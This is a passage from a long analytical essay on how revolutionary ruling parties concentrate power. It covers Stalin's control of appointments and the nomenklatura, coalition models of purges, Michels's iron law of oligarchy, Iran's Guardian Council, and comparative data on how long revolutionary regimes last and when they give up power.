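Four-fifths of the voting delegates had joined the party before 1921, so these were not recent recruits with doubtful loyalties. The party statutes still required a two-thirds vote to expel a Central Committee member, but Khrushchev said that in most of these cases the Central Committee never considered the question. Shlyapnikov had avoided expulsion under this rule by a single vote in 1921, but it did not stop the state from shooting him in September 1937.

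Khrushchev was not a neutral witness. Meduza's *70 years ago, Khrushchev broke the USSR’s silence on Stalinism* (2026) points out that he ran the Moscow party from 1935, publicly called for more arrests, and led the party in Ukraine from 1938, at the height of the purges. His figures are believable because they came from an official inquiry and deeply embarrassed the party. His explanation is less believable because he blamed Stalin's character, began the story in 1934, and praised the earlier campaign against the opposition as necessary.

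But one of his own remarks undermines this division between a good campaign and a bad terror. He said that Stalin still took account of his colleagues' opinions before the 1934 congress, and increasingly ignored them once the opposition groups had been liquidated politically. If so, the party removed a restraint on Stalin when it destroyed the opposition.

### Why the opposition kept declaring its loyalty

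The opposition understood much of this at the time. In 1927, Trotsky, Zinoviev and eleven other Central Committee members signed a platform in which they complained that elections inside the party were dying out, that nobody could remove regional leaders, and that congresses met without free discussion beforehand. Yet they also promised in it to fight "with all our force against the formation of two parties".

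One reason dissenting Bolsheviks had no other organisation to turn to is that they believed in single-party rule themselves and thought only their party could bring about socialism. In 1921 Trotsky defended the party's right to rule even against the workers' wishes. In 1923 he wrote that the Bolsheviks were the only party in the country and that under the dictatorship it could not be otherwise.

The opposition also feared that, with the workers still exhausted, a split in the party could bring capitalism back. Molyneux says Trotsky considered it a duty to stay loyal until the last possible moment, since there was no alternative. A revolution in Germany or elsewhere might still have saved the situation.

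The opposition's leaders were partly to blame for the lack of an alternative, because they had helped to suppress the other parties and had supported the ban on factions when it was used against others. Max Shachtman, an American former follower of Trotsky, later argued that this was bound to hurt them too. Any serious dispute inside a party, he wrote, eventually becomes an appeal to people outside it, so a party that denies rights to outsiders will sooner or later have to deny them to its own members. Molyneux accepts the point but replies that timing mattered, and that Trotsky was trying to hold on until help arrived from abroad. That is a reasonable defence of waiting in 1923 but a much weaker one by 1927, and Trotsky did not call for a new party until 1933, when the opposition inside Russia no longer existed.

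Loyalty also made the opposition easier to defeat, because the leadership could demand that members prove it by admitting their mistakes. In October 1926 the opposition's leaders signed a statement confessing that they had broken party discipline. Zinoviev and Kamenev recanted after their defeat in 1927, and the party readmitted them. In August 1936 they confessed at a show trial to plotting murders, and the state shot them the same night or the next morning.

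It's far from clear that open defiance would have worked better. On 7 November 1927, the tenth anniversary of the revolution, the opposition marched through Moscow and Leningrad with its own banners. Police and party squads broke up the marches with little resistance from the crowds.

### A model of how ruling groups shrink

Doctrine explains a good deal about why Bolsheviks submitted to the party, but rulers who share no doctrine also turn on one another. Three economists, Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008), showed in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* that this can happen with no ideology at all, as long as nobody can make a promise stick. Their model, in its simplest form, makes these assumptions:

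- Each member of the ruling group has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows.
- Any set of members with more than half of the group's current power can eliminate the others, who lose their power and never return.
- The survivors share the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power. Everyone therefore wants a smaller group, provided that he is in it.
- Nobody can bind himself not to attack his allies later.
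- Everyone can work out what would happen next.

A group is stable if it contains no smaller stable group with more than half of the whole group's power. A person alone is always stable. A pair is stable only if the two have exactly equal power, since otherwise the stronger has more than half and eliminates the weaker.

Now take three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so an alliance needs more than 6. Nobody has that much alone, but any two together do (3 + 4 = 7, 3 + 5 = 8, 4 + 5 = 9). Suppose the strongest member suggests to the middle one that they get rid of the weakest. They could do it, but the total would then be 9, and the strongest member would have more than half and eliminate the middle one. Knowing this, the middle member refuses. The weaker partner in each of the other pairs has the same reason to refuse, so the trio survives.

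Add a fourth member with a power of 10. The total is now 22, so an alliance needs more than 11:

| Alliance | Combined power | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 alone | 10 | Too weak to eliminate the others |
| Any two of 3, 4 and 5 | 7 to 9 | Too weak |
| 10 and one other | 13 to 15 | 10 would then eliminate his partner |
| 10 and two others | 17 to 19 | 10 would have more than half and eliminate both |
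| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | Strong enough, and stable afterwards |

The three weaker members therefore remove the strongest. He has almost half the group's power, so no one can safely ally with him. The other three don't need to trust one another, because each can see that he might be removed next if the trio broke up.

The result depends on the exact numbers. If the member with 5 grew to 8, he would have more than half of the trio's new total of 15 and could eliminate both his allies.

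### Where the model fits Soviet politics and where it fails

The model fits the start of the struggle to succeed Lenin quite well. Trotsky had run the Red Army and was the most famous Bolshevik after Lenin. Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev allied against him in 1923, largely because each feared Trotsky more than the other two. In December 1925, at the party congress where he defeated Zinoviev and Kamenev, Stalin said he had refused Zinoviev's demand to expel Trotsky because cutting off one member today would mean cutting off another tomorrow and a third the day after, until nobody was left.

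Acemoglu and his colleagues also apply the model to the Politburo of Stalin's later years, giving its five members powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. The strongest member has just under half the total of 42. The other four have 22 between them and could remove him, but the three weakest would then remove the member with 10, so he won't join them and all five survive. If the strongest member dies, the three weakest remove the member with 10, as in the four-member example. After Stalin died in March 1953, the strongest of his heirs seemed to be Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the police. His colleagues arrested him that June and had him shot in December.

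In other respects the model fits badly:

- **Power was not fixed.** If it had been, Stalin's alliance with Zinoviev and Kamenev should have lasted. It broke up because Stalin kept gaining power, mainly through his control of appointments, and the model does not explain how anyone gains power.
- **People misjudged what would follow.** Zinoviev and Kamenev seem to have thought that they could manage Stalin. Radek saw the risk to himself and accepted it out of loyalty to the party, which a purely self-interested member would not do.
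- **Majorities could not form freely.** In the model, any majority can act as soon as it wants to. The ban on factions made it dangerous even to find out who agreed with you, so a majority of the Central Committee could have feared Stalin without any of its members being able to rely on the others.
- **Most of the victims had no power to lose.** The police recorded about 680,000 executions for political crimes in 1937 and 1938, and most of the dead were ordinary people outside the party. Killing them did nothing to increase anyone's share in the model's sense.
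- **Later leaders kept a promise.** After Beria they stopped killing one another. Meduza notes that the security police lost the power to arrest senior party figures without the Central Committee's approval. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, he kept his life and got a pension.

The ban on factions best explains how the insiders lost the ability to object. It favored whoever already controlled the party machine, because he could meet officials and count votes as part of his job, while his critics broke the rules by doing the same.

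The change after 1953 shows that leaders can sometimes solve the trust problem that drives the model. Stalin's heirs may have managed it because they had all lived in fear of arrest. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys more recent work on dictatorships that looks well beyond struggles among insiders. That work treats the collapse of a ruler's own coalition as one danger among several, along with palace coups and mass protests.

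### Revolutions without a great purge

Several revolutionary parties stayed in power without destroying their own leadership. The political scientists Levitsky and Way list Cuba, Mozambique and Vietnam among the countries where a cohesive mass party helped the regime survive the economic crises and loss of foreign support around the end of the Cold War. None of the three had anything like Stalin's purge of the Central Committee, and neither did Nicaragua under the Sandinistas, who took power in 1979.

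Vietnam's leaders sometimes demoted a colleague without ruining him. Truong Chinh lost his post as head of the party in 1956 over a disastrous land reform, but stayed in the Politburo and got the job back thirty years later. In Nicaragua, the nine men who ran the Sandinista party came from three rival factions, and all nine still led it when it lost an election in 1990.

Some of these parties treated their critics harshly. Vietnam arrested dozens of officials in 1967 for supposedly opposing the party line. Mozambique's ruling party, Frelimo, drove out its main dissidents before independence in 1975 and secretly executed several of them afterwards. But neither party came close to killing most of its Central Committee, so large purges are one way to concentrate power but not a necessary one.

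Castro needed to remove far fewer insiders. In October 1959 Huber Matos, one of the revolution's senior commanders, resigned in protest at the growing influence of communists in the government. Castro had him arrested, and a court sentenced him to twenty years in prison, which he served in full. Many other former allies left for Florida. By the time Cuba's new Communist Party got its first Central Committee in 1965, the committee had hardly any members Castro might have wanted to purge.

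## Controlling appointments and armed force

Castro picked Cuba's first Central Committee himself. The Bolshevik party was older, and its rules had members elect local committees and, indirectly, a congress that chose the leadership. No congress ever voted to give up those elections, but in the early 1920s a few offices in Moscow gained a lot of influence over who won them, mostly by doing necessary administrative work.

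### The appointment loop

The party's Secretariat began as a clerical office. Archontology's *USSR*, a reference guide to Soviet offices, describes the secretaries' work before the Bolsheviks took power as purely technical. A party congress formalized the Secretariat in March 1919, and on 3 April 1922 Stalin became its head, with the new title of general secretary. The same day, Lenin drafted instructions for the Central Committee that told the secretaries to publish their reception hours and leave minor work to assistants. Pravda reported the appointment in a brief notice, *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922).

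The Secretariat's main instrument was the Registration and Distribution Department, which kept files on communist officials and sent them where the party needed them. By 1922 its work had become part of a loop:

1. The Secretariat recommends someone as secretary of a provincial party committee, and the committee elects him.
2. The provincial secretary manages the conference that chooses delegates to the national congress, often from a list he has prepared.
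3. The delegates elect the Central Committee.
4. The Central Committee confirms the Secretariat.

Historians sometimes call this a "circular flow of power" (Harris 2009, *Stalin as General Secretary*). Every step had some basis in the party's rules, which from 1922 let higher bodies confirm local secretaries. According to the historian Alexander Reznik, Vyacheslav Molotov, one of Stalin's fellow secretaries, defended changes to party procedure that year by saying they matched existing practice.

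In the year before the congress of April 1923, the department made about 10,000 assignments, roughly half of them to responsible posts. During 1922 the centre removed or transferred 37 provincial secretaries and recommended 42 new ones. Yevgeny Preobrazhensky, a critic of the leadership, told the congress that about 30% of provincial secretaries held their posts on the Central Committee's recommendation. The others knew that the centre could move them too.

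The loop also worked against minorities because the party elected its congresses in stages. The opposition, by its own count, won 36% of the vote at Moscow's district conferences in the winter of 1923–24, but only 18% at the conference for the whole province. At the national conference that January, it had three votes. Pressure from officials probably explains some of the drop, but staged elections can shrink a minority without any cheating. A group with 36% support in every district sends no delegates to the next stage if the majority in each district takes them all.

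### Did Stalin fill the party with his own men?

Harris (2017), in *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, found very little evidence in the Secretariat's archives that it chose people for their loyalty to Stalin, contrary to the usual account that he gave local secretaries their jobs in return for their votes. By the mid-1920s the party had more than 500,000 members, and the Secretariat could hardly keep track of them. It wrote in one document that it was assigning officials "completely blindly". Stalin (1923) publicly admitted something similar in *The Twelfth Congress of the R.C.P. (B.)*, where he described an attempt to draft a thousand party workers from Moscow for posts elsewhere. The Central Committee registered about 1,500 people, 700 actually went, and the places that received them thought about 300 were more or less suitable.

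Harris thinks local secretaries backed Stalin for reasons of their own. They were trying to run provinces with tiny budgets, few trained staff and constant feuds between party and soviet officials. When Trotsky demanded in late 1923 that members elect all party committees and the centre stop assigning officials, many secretaries expected chaos. They also stood to lose their jobs, although Harris thinks the fear of chaos mattered more. Every later round of the dispute interrupted their work, so few of them objected when the party expelled Trotsky.

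This correction is convincing, but it makes the loop look sturdier, since Stalin did not need to know the secretaries personally or inspire their devotion as long as they preferred appointment to election. The archives also show more clearly how the Secretariat chose people than how it removed them, and a few well-known removals can make everyone else careful. At the 1923 congress, Stalin defended the recall of a group of Georgian communists who had resisted merging Georgia into a federation with its neighbours. He said they had disobeyed the Central Committee and that their own party had rejected them by large majorities. He also mentioned that the Central Committee had earlier forced the Georgian party to accept the same people.

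Nikita Khrushchev's career shows the strength and limits of the loop. In June 1957 most of the party's inner cabinet voted to remove him as party leader. He insisted that only the Central Committee could do that, and military aircraft helped bring its members to Moscow. Many were provincial secretaries who owed him their promotions, and they kept him in office. He then introduced rules that forced a share of officials out at every party election, and split most provincial committees in two. By October 1964 many Central Committee members had more to fear from Khrushchev than from a successor, and the committee dismissed him.

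### The lists

Stalin told the 1923 congress that his department had so far dealt only with party committees and should now cover every branch of the administration. It had started with about 1,300 factory managers. Only 29% were party members, but they ran the bigger plants, which employed over 300,000 workers in total, while the other managers' plants employed at most 250,000. He wanted the department to grow so that the party could "keep hold of all the threads" of the economy and the state.

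The result was the nomenklatura, a set of lists of posts that nobody could fill without a party committee's approval. The word later also came to mean the people who held those posts. The party approved the first twelve lists in 1923 (Boldovsky and Pivovarov, *Nomenklatura Policy of the Central Committee, 1939–1948*, 2018). That November, Moscow sent local parties the lists for two grades of post, along with questionnaires and index cards (Elizarov, *The Organisational Structure of Nomenklatura Work in the Belorussian SSR*, 2021). The lists included elected posts, so a soviet, for instance, still elected its chairman, but only after the party committee had chosen him.

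The system for managing appointments was crude at first. In Belarus, ten people ran the district offices that kept the files, and only one of them had finished secondary school. According to Boldovsky and Pivovarov, the Central Committee's own lists grew from 21,891 posts in early 1939 to 127,879 in May 1941, by which time they included steamship captains and heads of university departments. The staff warned that they could not keep up, and drafted a shorter list of about 68,000. Some 14,000 of those posts were military and another 6,000 belonged to the NKVD, which ran the political police, the border troops and the labour camps. Together, these made up almost three in ten of the posts that the party's centre still wanted to fill itself.

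The party built up its control of the army over many years. Stalin reported in 1923 that communists made up 24% of commanders above platoon level, up from 16% a year earlier. Some of Trotsky's colleagues feared that he would use the army against them. In January 1925 the Central Committee voted to remove him as war commissar, and he left quietly. He believed in the party's authority. To resist, he would also have needed officers willing to defy the party, which had already replaced the head of the army's political department, who had sided with him.

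### Lenin's late warning

Lenin had defended the centre's control of appointments, telling the congress of March 1922 that the Central Committee could not direct policy if it lost the right to assign people to posts (quoted in Boldovsky and Pivovarov). In December, when he was seriously ill, he wrote notes for the next congress that became known as his testament. In them he warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power as general secretary and might not always use it carefully enough. In a postscript, which most editions date to 4 January 1923, Lenin (1922) called Stalin "too rude" for the post and asked his comrades to find a way to replace him with someone more tolerant, loyal and polite.

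Lenin was right about Stalin, but a politer general secretary would have had the same files and the same power to reassign people. Lenin also proposed a much larger Central Committee, mainly to prevent a split between Stalin and Trotsky. Stalin embraced the idea. He told the 1923 congress that a core of ten to fifteen leaders risked becoming "high priests", and asked for at least forty members instead of 27, including independent people. When a critic challenged the word "independent", Stalin explained that he did not mean independent of Leninism. The congress agreed to forty. The plan diluted the old leadership, as Lenin had hoped, but it also gave delegates thirteen more seats to fill while the Secretariat's influence over them was growing.

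Lenin's widow gave the notes to the leadership in May 1924, four months after he died. Officials read them to congress delegations in closed meetings. Zinoviev and Kamenev, who still thought Trotsky was the greater danger, argued for keeping Stalin in his post, and he held it until his last years.

### Michels's iron law

Robert Michels, a German sociologist, had predicted something like this in *Political Parties* (1911), though he was writing about organisations with no secret police. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which was committed to equality and had fairly free internal elections, yet re-elected the same leaders for decades. He called the tendency the "iron law of oligarchy". The argument runs roughly as follows:

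1. Thousands of people cannot negotiate, keep accounts or draft policy together, so a large organisation has to delegate.
2. The work takes skill, so the organisation hires full-time officials, who get better at it with practice.
3. The officials come to control the newspaper, the money, the agenda and the rules of debate.
4. Most members have little time for meetings and are glad that someone else goes. They come to depend on the officials, and challengers look inexperienced beside them.
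5. An official who used to be a manual worker does not want to go back to the factory. He starts to treat any threat to his position as a threat to the organisation.

This argument doesn't require anyone to be wicked or to decide that the officials should rule, and it fits the Secretariat well. It also helps explain what Robert Daniels (1957), in *The Secretariat and the Local Organizations in the Russian Communist Party, 1921-1923*, calls a paradox. Lenin designed a disciplined, unified party to make a revolution, but the party fully took that form only after the civil war, when it had a country to administer.

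But most of the steps describe tendencies, and Michels said little about what might block them. Long-serving leaders may also be doing what members want. The best test would be a large organisation whose members regularly remove their leaders.

### The printers who voted their leaders out

Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied one in *Union Democracy* (1956). The International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada, had roughly 100,000 members and two lasting internal parties. The parties put up rival candidates for national office, and members voted out sitting presidents in 1938 and 1944. The three sociologists traced the union's history and interviewed several hundred members of its New York branch. The conditions they thought had kept competition alive were mostly missing from the Bolshevik party:

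| | The printers' union | The Bolshevik party in the 1920s |
|---|---|---|
| Local branches | Strong local unions came first, and kept their own funds and leaders | The Secretariat could transfer local leaders |
| Losing office | A defeated official could go back to printing at similar pay and status | A defeated official could lose his career, and often his home |
| Life outside meetings | Printers worked odd hours and mixed with one another in clubs and sports teams that the leaders did not run | Critics who met privately risked a charge of forming a faction |
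| Organised opposition | Members regarded it as normal, and it could reach them through the union's journal | The party had banned factions, and the leadership controlled the press |

The printers were also well educated and fairly similar to one another, so neither side had much to fear from losing. The study shows that the iron law does not always hold, but it offers little other comfort, because it deliberately examined a rare exception and accepted that most unions behaved as Michels said. A single case also cannot show which of the conditions were essential.

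It also helped the American printers that their union's leaders could not have opponents arrested. Moscow's printers had an independent union too, and its members kept electing Mensheviks after 1917. In May 1920, Viktor Chernov, the fugitive chairman of the Constituent Assembly, spoke at a meeting the union held for visiting British trade unionists. The government arrested the union's leaders soon afterwards and installed new ones.

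### Djilas's new class

Michels explained why officials keep their posts, and Milovan Djilas tried to explain how they use them. Djilas had been one of the four or five most powerful communists in Yugoslavia until 1954, when the party expelled him from its leadership for demanding more democracy. He was in prison when *The New Class* was published in New York in 1957. He argued that whoever controls the use of property and enjoys the income from it is its real owner, whatever the law says. In communist countries the state owned the factories and party officials controlled the state, so he concluded that the officials collectively owned the factories. They took their share as better housing, access to special shops, cars and country houses. On this view, they had an interest in keeping their monopoly on power and would defend it even if they stopped believing in communism.

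Boldovsky and Pivovarov deny that the nomenklatura was an elite. They call its members ordinary managers whose careers depended entirely on carrying out the tasks the party and state set them. Christian Rakovsky, a Soviet oppositionist, analysed the same officials in 1928. The historian Moshe Lewin points out that Rakovsky called them a ruling stratum and avoided the word "class" because they did not own factories or land as capitalists and feudal lords had.

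The objection is strong for Stalin's lifetime. An official could not sell his post or leave it to his children, and he might not survive in it. Elizarov names the five people who took charge of the departments of the Belarusian Central Committee in 1934, including the one that supervised leading party officials. The state later shot all five. Djilas's description fits the decades after 1953 better, when officials were safe from execution and often stayed in one post for many years. His claim about officials' interests matters more here than whether they formed a class, and it is plausible even for people who could lose everything. Officials had comforts that other citizens lacked, and a free election would have put those comforts at risk.

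### Iran's vetting bodies and Revolutionary Guards

Iran's constitution openly sets out a similar loop. The supreme leader appoints six jurists to the twelve-member Guardian Council. Parliament elects the other six, all lawyers, from candidates nominated by the head of the judiciary, whom the leader also appoints. The council vets candidates for the presidency, parliament and the Assembly of Experts, an elected body of clerics that chooses the leader and can dismiss him. So the leader's appointees help decide who can run for the body that supervises him. In 2016 about 800 people applied to run for the Assembly's 88 seats, and the council approved roughly a fifth of them. It rejected Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the republic's founder.

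Unlike the Soviet Union, Iran has held elections with some real competition, and the results have occasionally surprised its rulers. In 1997 Mohammad Khatami, a cleric who promised more freedom and the rule of law, won the presidency with about 70% of the vote, and his allies won parliament three years later. They passed a bill to limit the Guardian Council's power to vet candidates, but the council also reviews legislation and rejected the bill. Before the 2004 parliamentary election, it barred more than 2,000 candidates, including about 80 sitting deputies, and the reformers lost their majority.

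Voters who object to this face opposition from the Revolutionary Guards. Khomeini founded the force in 1979, partly because he distrusted the regular army, which had served the Shah. It has its own ground, naval and air forces and controls a large volunteer militia, the Basij. Its commander answers to the leader, not to the president. During student protests in July 1999, 24 Guards commanders wrote to Khatami warning that their patience was running out. The Guards and the Basij helped crush the mass protests of 2009 and 2022.

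The Guards have also built large businesses in construction, oil and telecommunications, which give their officers interests much like those Djilas described. These businesses tie them to the system but give them money and influence that a leader cannot easily take back.

### The people who carry out the orders

A general secretary or supreme leader cannot personally count the ballots, vet the candidates or clear a street. Unless machines can do that work, he needs many people who expect to be better off obeying than refusing. They have reason to expect this when the centre controls their careers and decides who gets promoted and who loses a flat or a pension. But this works only while they think the centre will still be in power to reward them.

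On 11 February 1979 the Shah's generals declared the army neutral, and his last government fell that day. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB (the political police) and several other senior officials tried to seize power in Moscow. On paper they commanded nearly all the armed force in the country, and the party had approved each officer's appointment. But some of those officers refused to storm the building where the Russian parliament was holding out, others waited to see who would win, and the coup collapsed in three days.

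## How often victorious movements kept power, and which gave it up

The Soviet regime had lasted almost seventy-four years when the coup of August 1991 failed. Famous cases like this are a poor guide to how victorious movements usually behave, because people remember the ones that lasted longest or killed the most. To judge fairly how often such movements kept power, we need a list compiled by a set rule, including those that lost power quickly or gave it back.

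### Twenty revolutionary regimes

In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way (2022) identified twenty revolutionary autocracies, meaning authoritarian regimes born of a violent social revolution. They started from an existing data set of 355 autocracies since 1900 and kept those whose leaders came from outside the state and took power irregularly, which ruled out elections, successions and military coups. Then they dropped governments that had not tried to transform both the state and society. To catch revolutions too brief for the data set, they also checked 219 autocratic leaders who had held power for less than a year, which added Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919 to reach the total of twenty.

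Sorting the twenty by how they ended shows how seldom such a regime has left office because voters told it to:

| What happened | Regimes |
|---|---|
| Still in power in 2022 | Algeria, Angola, China, Cuba, Eritrea, Iran, Mozambique, Rwanda, Vietnam |
| Lost a war within five years | Finland, Hungary, Cambodia, Afghanistan (the Taliban of 1996–2001) |
| Fell to their own armies | Bolivia, Guinea-Bissau |
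| Fell in the collapse of European communism, 1990–91 | Albania, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia |
| Lost a national election and handed over | Nicaragua in 1990, Mexico in 2000 |

Mexico's revolutionary regime was eighty-five years old when it lost at the polls, so Nicaragua is the only case where the people who made the revolution accepted an electoral defeat.

These regimes also lasted much longer than other autocracies. Levitsky and Way estimate that 71% of them survived for at least 30 years, compared with 19% of other autocracies. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) puts their average lifespan at nearly 40 years, compared with 15 for the others.

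Anyone can check the 71% from the list of dates. It turns out to leave out Finland and Hungary, which were not in the original data set. Of the other eighteen regimes, four fell within twelve years. Eritrea and Rwanda had not reached thirty when the data ended, so they drop out of the count partway. Guinea-Bissau then fell in its twenty-fifth year, when twelve were left:

- without Finland and Hungary: 14/18 × 11/12 = 71%
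- with them: 14/20 × 11/12 = 64%

The gap between 64% and 19% is still very large. But with so few regimes, two short-lived ones move the figure by seven points.

Revolutionary regimes might have lasted for some other reason, such as oil money or a growing economy. Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020), in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, tested this by comparing regimes while holding such factors constant. Their results convert into a yearly risk of collapse, where 100% would mean the same risk as other autocracies:

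| Factors held constant | Regimes included | Relative yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Income, growth, population, oil and gas | Main data set | 26% |
| The same, plus type of regime | Main data set | 39% |
| Income, growth, population, oil and gas | Finland and Hungary added | 35% |
| The same, plus type of regime | Finland and Hungary added | 52% |
| Income, growth, population, oil and gas | Six longest-lived revolutionary regimes removed | 47% |
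| The same, plus type of regime | Six longest-lived revolutionary regimes removed | 71% |

The rows come from slightly different versions of the model, so small differences between them mean little. "Type of regime" means whether a party, an army, a royal family or one man rules. Holding it constant is a severe test, because revolutions tend to produce strong ruling parties, and the comparison then excludes any durability that comes from the party. In that test, the result is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level once Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam are excluded. This shows that the evidence comes from a handful of countries, but it doesn't refute the finding, because removing the longest survivors is bound to weaken a finding about survival.

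### Why war made them last

Levitsky and Way's explanation begins with weakness. Way joked, in Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), that in 1917 the Bolsheviks "barely controlled a few couches" in a former girls' school in Petrograd. A ruler in that position would normally look for allies. Revolutionaries usually attack powerful interests instead, by seizing land, repudiating debts or trying to spread the revolution abroad. Levitsky and Way argue that the wish to hold on to power cannot fully explain such risks, and that ideology very often drives them. Strong-willed leaders, foreign backing and pressure from workers or peasants can also push a government that way. From there the sequence runs as follows:

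1. The radical policies provoke a counter-revolution, a foreign war or both.
2. If the regime survives, its leaders feel besieged and treat anyone who defects as a traitor.
3. The war forces them to build a large army and police, which they staff with their own comrades. Cuba's forces grew from about 5,000 men to 300,000.
4. The war also gives them the means and the excuse to destroy rival parties, landowners, churches and anyone else who could organise an opposition.

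The resulting regime has a united leadership, loyal armed forces and weak opponents. These protect it against splits among its leaders, coups and mass protest, which bring down most dictatorships.

Revolutionaries took over three Portuguese colonies in Africa in 1974 and 1975. In Angola and Mozambique they governed radically, fought long civil wars and stayed in power. In Guinea-Bissau a moderate faction prevailed and made peace with Portugal. Guinea-Bissau looked the most stable of the three for a few years, but it had a coup in 1980 and the regime fell in 1999. Moderation weakened the regime without making it democratic. The same is true of Algeria, where the revolutionaries avoided another war but never gave up power.

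The statistical evidence for the steps in between is mixed, and it is stronger for the loyalty of revolutionary armies than for their unusual size. Lachapelle and colleagues found that revolutionary regimes faced coup attempts at a little over half the rate of other autocracies. The World reports that they also had weaker civil societies, larger armies and parties with more control over both army and government. But the supplement to the 2020 article compares the armies of six revolutionary countries with a weighted blend of similar countries that had no revolution. Relative to population, only Cuba and Rwanda ended up with clearly larger forces than the blend. Nicaragua's were about the same, and those of Cambodia, China and Iran were smaller. For Cambodia and China, the blend matched badly even before the revolution, so those two comparisons are weak evidence.

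### What the twenty cases cannot show

Levitsky and Way selected the twenty regimes in a way that ensured all of them would be authoritarian. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Levitsky says their authoritarianism is "not by definition" but an empirical result. He is right in the narrow sense that a movement could remake society by force and then hold free elections. But he and Way drew their list from a data set of autocracies, so a movement that promptly did so would not have been in it. They also included only regimes that had imposed radical change by force, and they themselves argue that such change takes more coercion than liberal democracy can accommodate.

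The definition also leaves out many movements that won. Levitsky and Way exclude South Africa in 1994, the Philippines in 1986 and Tunisia in 2011 because the old state survived, and Uganda's rebels because they did not try to transform society. These exclusions make sense in a study of why some dictatorships last. But the 71% can't be used to estimate how likely a movement is to keep power for itself once it has won, because it covers only movements that had already become dictatorships.

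### Winning with and without violence

Working out how often victorious movements kept power requires a list of movements rather than regimes. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled one for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), covering 323 violent and non-violent campaigns that tried between 1900 and 2006 to bring down a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. About 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Five years after a successful campaign, 57% of countries were democracies if the campaign had been non-violent, compared with fewer than 6% if it had been violent.

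An earlier study from the American organisation Freedom House points the same way. For *How Freedom Is Won* (2005), Adrian Karatnycky and Peter Ackerman examined 67 countries that had moved away from authoritarian rule since 1972, and recorded how free each was in 2005:

| | Free | Partly free | Not free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no violence by the opposition | 31 (66%) | 11 (23%) | 5 (11%) |
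| Opposition violence | 4 (20%) | 12 (60%) | 4 (20%) |

The usual explanation is that a non-violent campaign needs large numbers of people from many parts of society, who can later withdraw their support. It also takes office without its own army. Rebels, by contrast, end up with "an awful lot of power, resources, and in particular guns", as Levitsky puts it.

But a movement's methods depend partly on the government it faces. A movement can march and strike against a fairly mild government, but may take up arms against one that shoots marchers. The milder government probably also leaves behind better courts and a freer press. Chenoweth and Stephan adjust for how democratic a country was beforehand, which helps, but no such adjustment can capture everything that made peaceful protest possible.

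The two research teams classify Iran differently. Chenoweth and Stephan count the movement against the Shah as a non-violent success because it consisted mostly of strikes and enormous marches, while Levitsky and Way count it as a violent social revolution. Both descriptions are defensible, and the result was clerical rule. Peaceful methods improve the odds of democracy, but more than four in ten successful non-violent campaigns had not produced it five years later. Iran's marchers had no control over the Revolutionary Guards, which Khomeini founded after they had won.

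### Losing power by mistake

In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined whether rulers who gave up power had meant to. He studied every democratisation he could identify between 1800 and 2015. Researchers disagree about what counts as one, so he used eight definitions, which gave him 270 episodes in all. He summarised each from histories, memoirs and newspapers, and judged whether the rulers had chosen democracy or brought it about by mistake.

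He defines a "mistake" as a choice that served the ruler's aims worse than an available alternative, even if it looked sensible given what the ruler knew. Rulers' mistakes "probably" or "very probably" contributed in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the definition of democratisation. In 14% to 31%, rulers deliberately chose democracy without making such a mistake. In the few remaining cases, they lost power without any obvious mistake. In half of all episodes, the ruler made at least two mistakes.

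Misjudging a vote is the mistake that matters most for movements that promised elections. In about 22% of cases on average, a ruler mishandled an election or referendum, often because he expected to win it. Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military dictator, held a referendum in 1988 on whether he should stay for another eight years, and he was certain he would win. His advisers had seen a fraudulent election disgrace Ferdinand Marcos, the Philippine dictator, two years earlier, and they thought it safest to make fraud impossible. When Pinochet lost, he wanted emergency powers, but the other members of the junta refused.

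Treisman's bar for a mistake is fairly low. He looks for ten kinds of error, and with hindsight one can find at least one of them in the last years of almost any fallen government. To guard against this, he marked doubtful cases as unclear and had a research assistant recode fourteen episodes without seeing his answers. The assistant attributed twelve of them to mistakes, the same number he had. A bigger limit, which he acknowledges, is that he studied only cases where democracy arrived, which leaves out the many rulers who made mistakes and kept power. The Bolsheviks held an election in November 1917, lost it and dissolved the elected assembly. Nobody in Petrograd could stop Lenin from doing this, whereas Pinochet had colleagues who could stop him from overriding a vote he lost.

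### George Washington, 1783 and 1797

George Washington commanded the American army in the war of independence against Britain. In March 1783, with peace close, his officers were camped at Newburgh, New York, and Congress had not paid them. An anonymous letter writer urged them not to disband until they were paid. Washington called a meeting and spoke against the plan, and the officers voted to trust Congress. That December he resigned his commission and went home to his plantation.

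Congress could not have stopped Washington from keeping power, because it could not levy taxes and had hardly any troops apart from his. The thirteen states were a more serious obstacle. Each had its own elected assembly, taxes and militia, and most had governed themselves in some form long before the war. There was no central state to take over, and by the end of 1783 most of his soldiers had gone home. A general who wanted to rule would have had to conquer the states one by one with an army he could not pay.

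His second departure was more clearly voluntary. He became president in 1789 and declined to stand for a third term in 1796. No law limited presidents to two terms until 1951, and he would very probably have won. But he shared power with an elected Congress and independent states, so he gave up much less than Lenin would have by stepping down.

### Portugal's Armed Forces Movement, 1974–76

On 25 April 1974 the Armed Forces Movement, a group of mostly junior Portuguese officers, overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted since the 1920s. The officers promised to hold elections for a constituent assembly within a year. Over the next few months the movement moved left, and its radical wing began to sound rather like the Bolsheviks. In March 1975 the movement set up a military Council of the Revolution. Before the election it made the main parties sign a pact that left supreme authority with the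 officers for at least three years.

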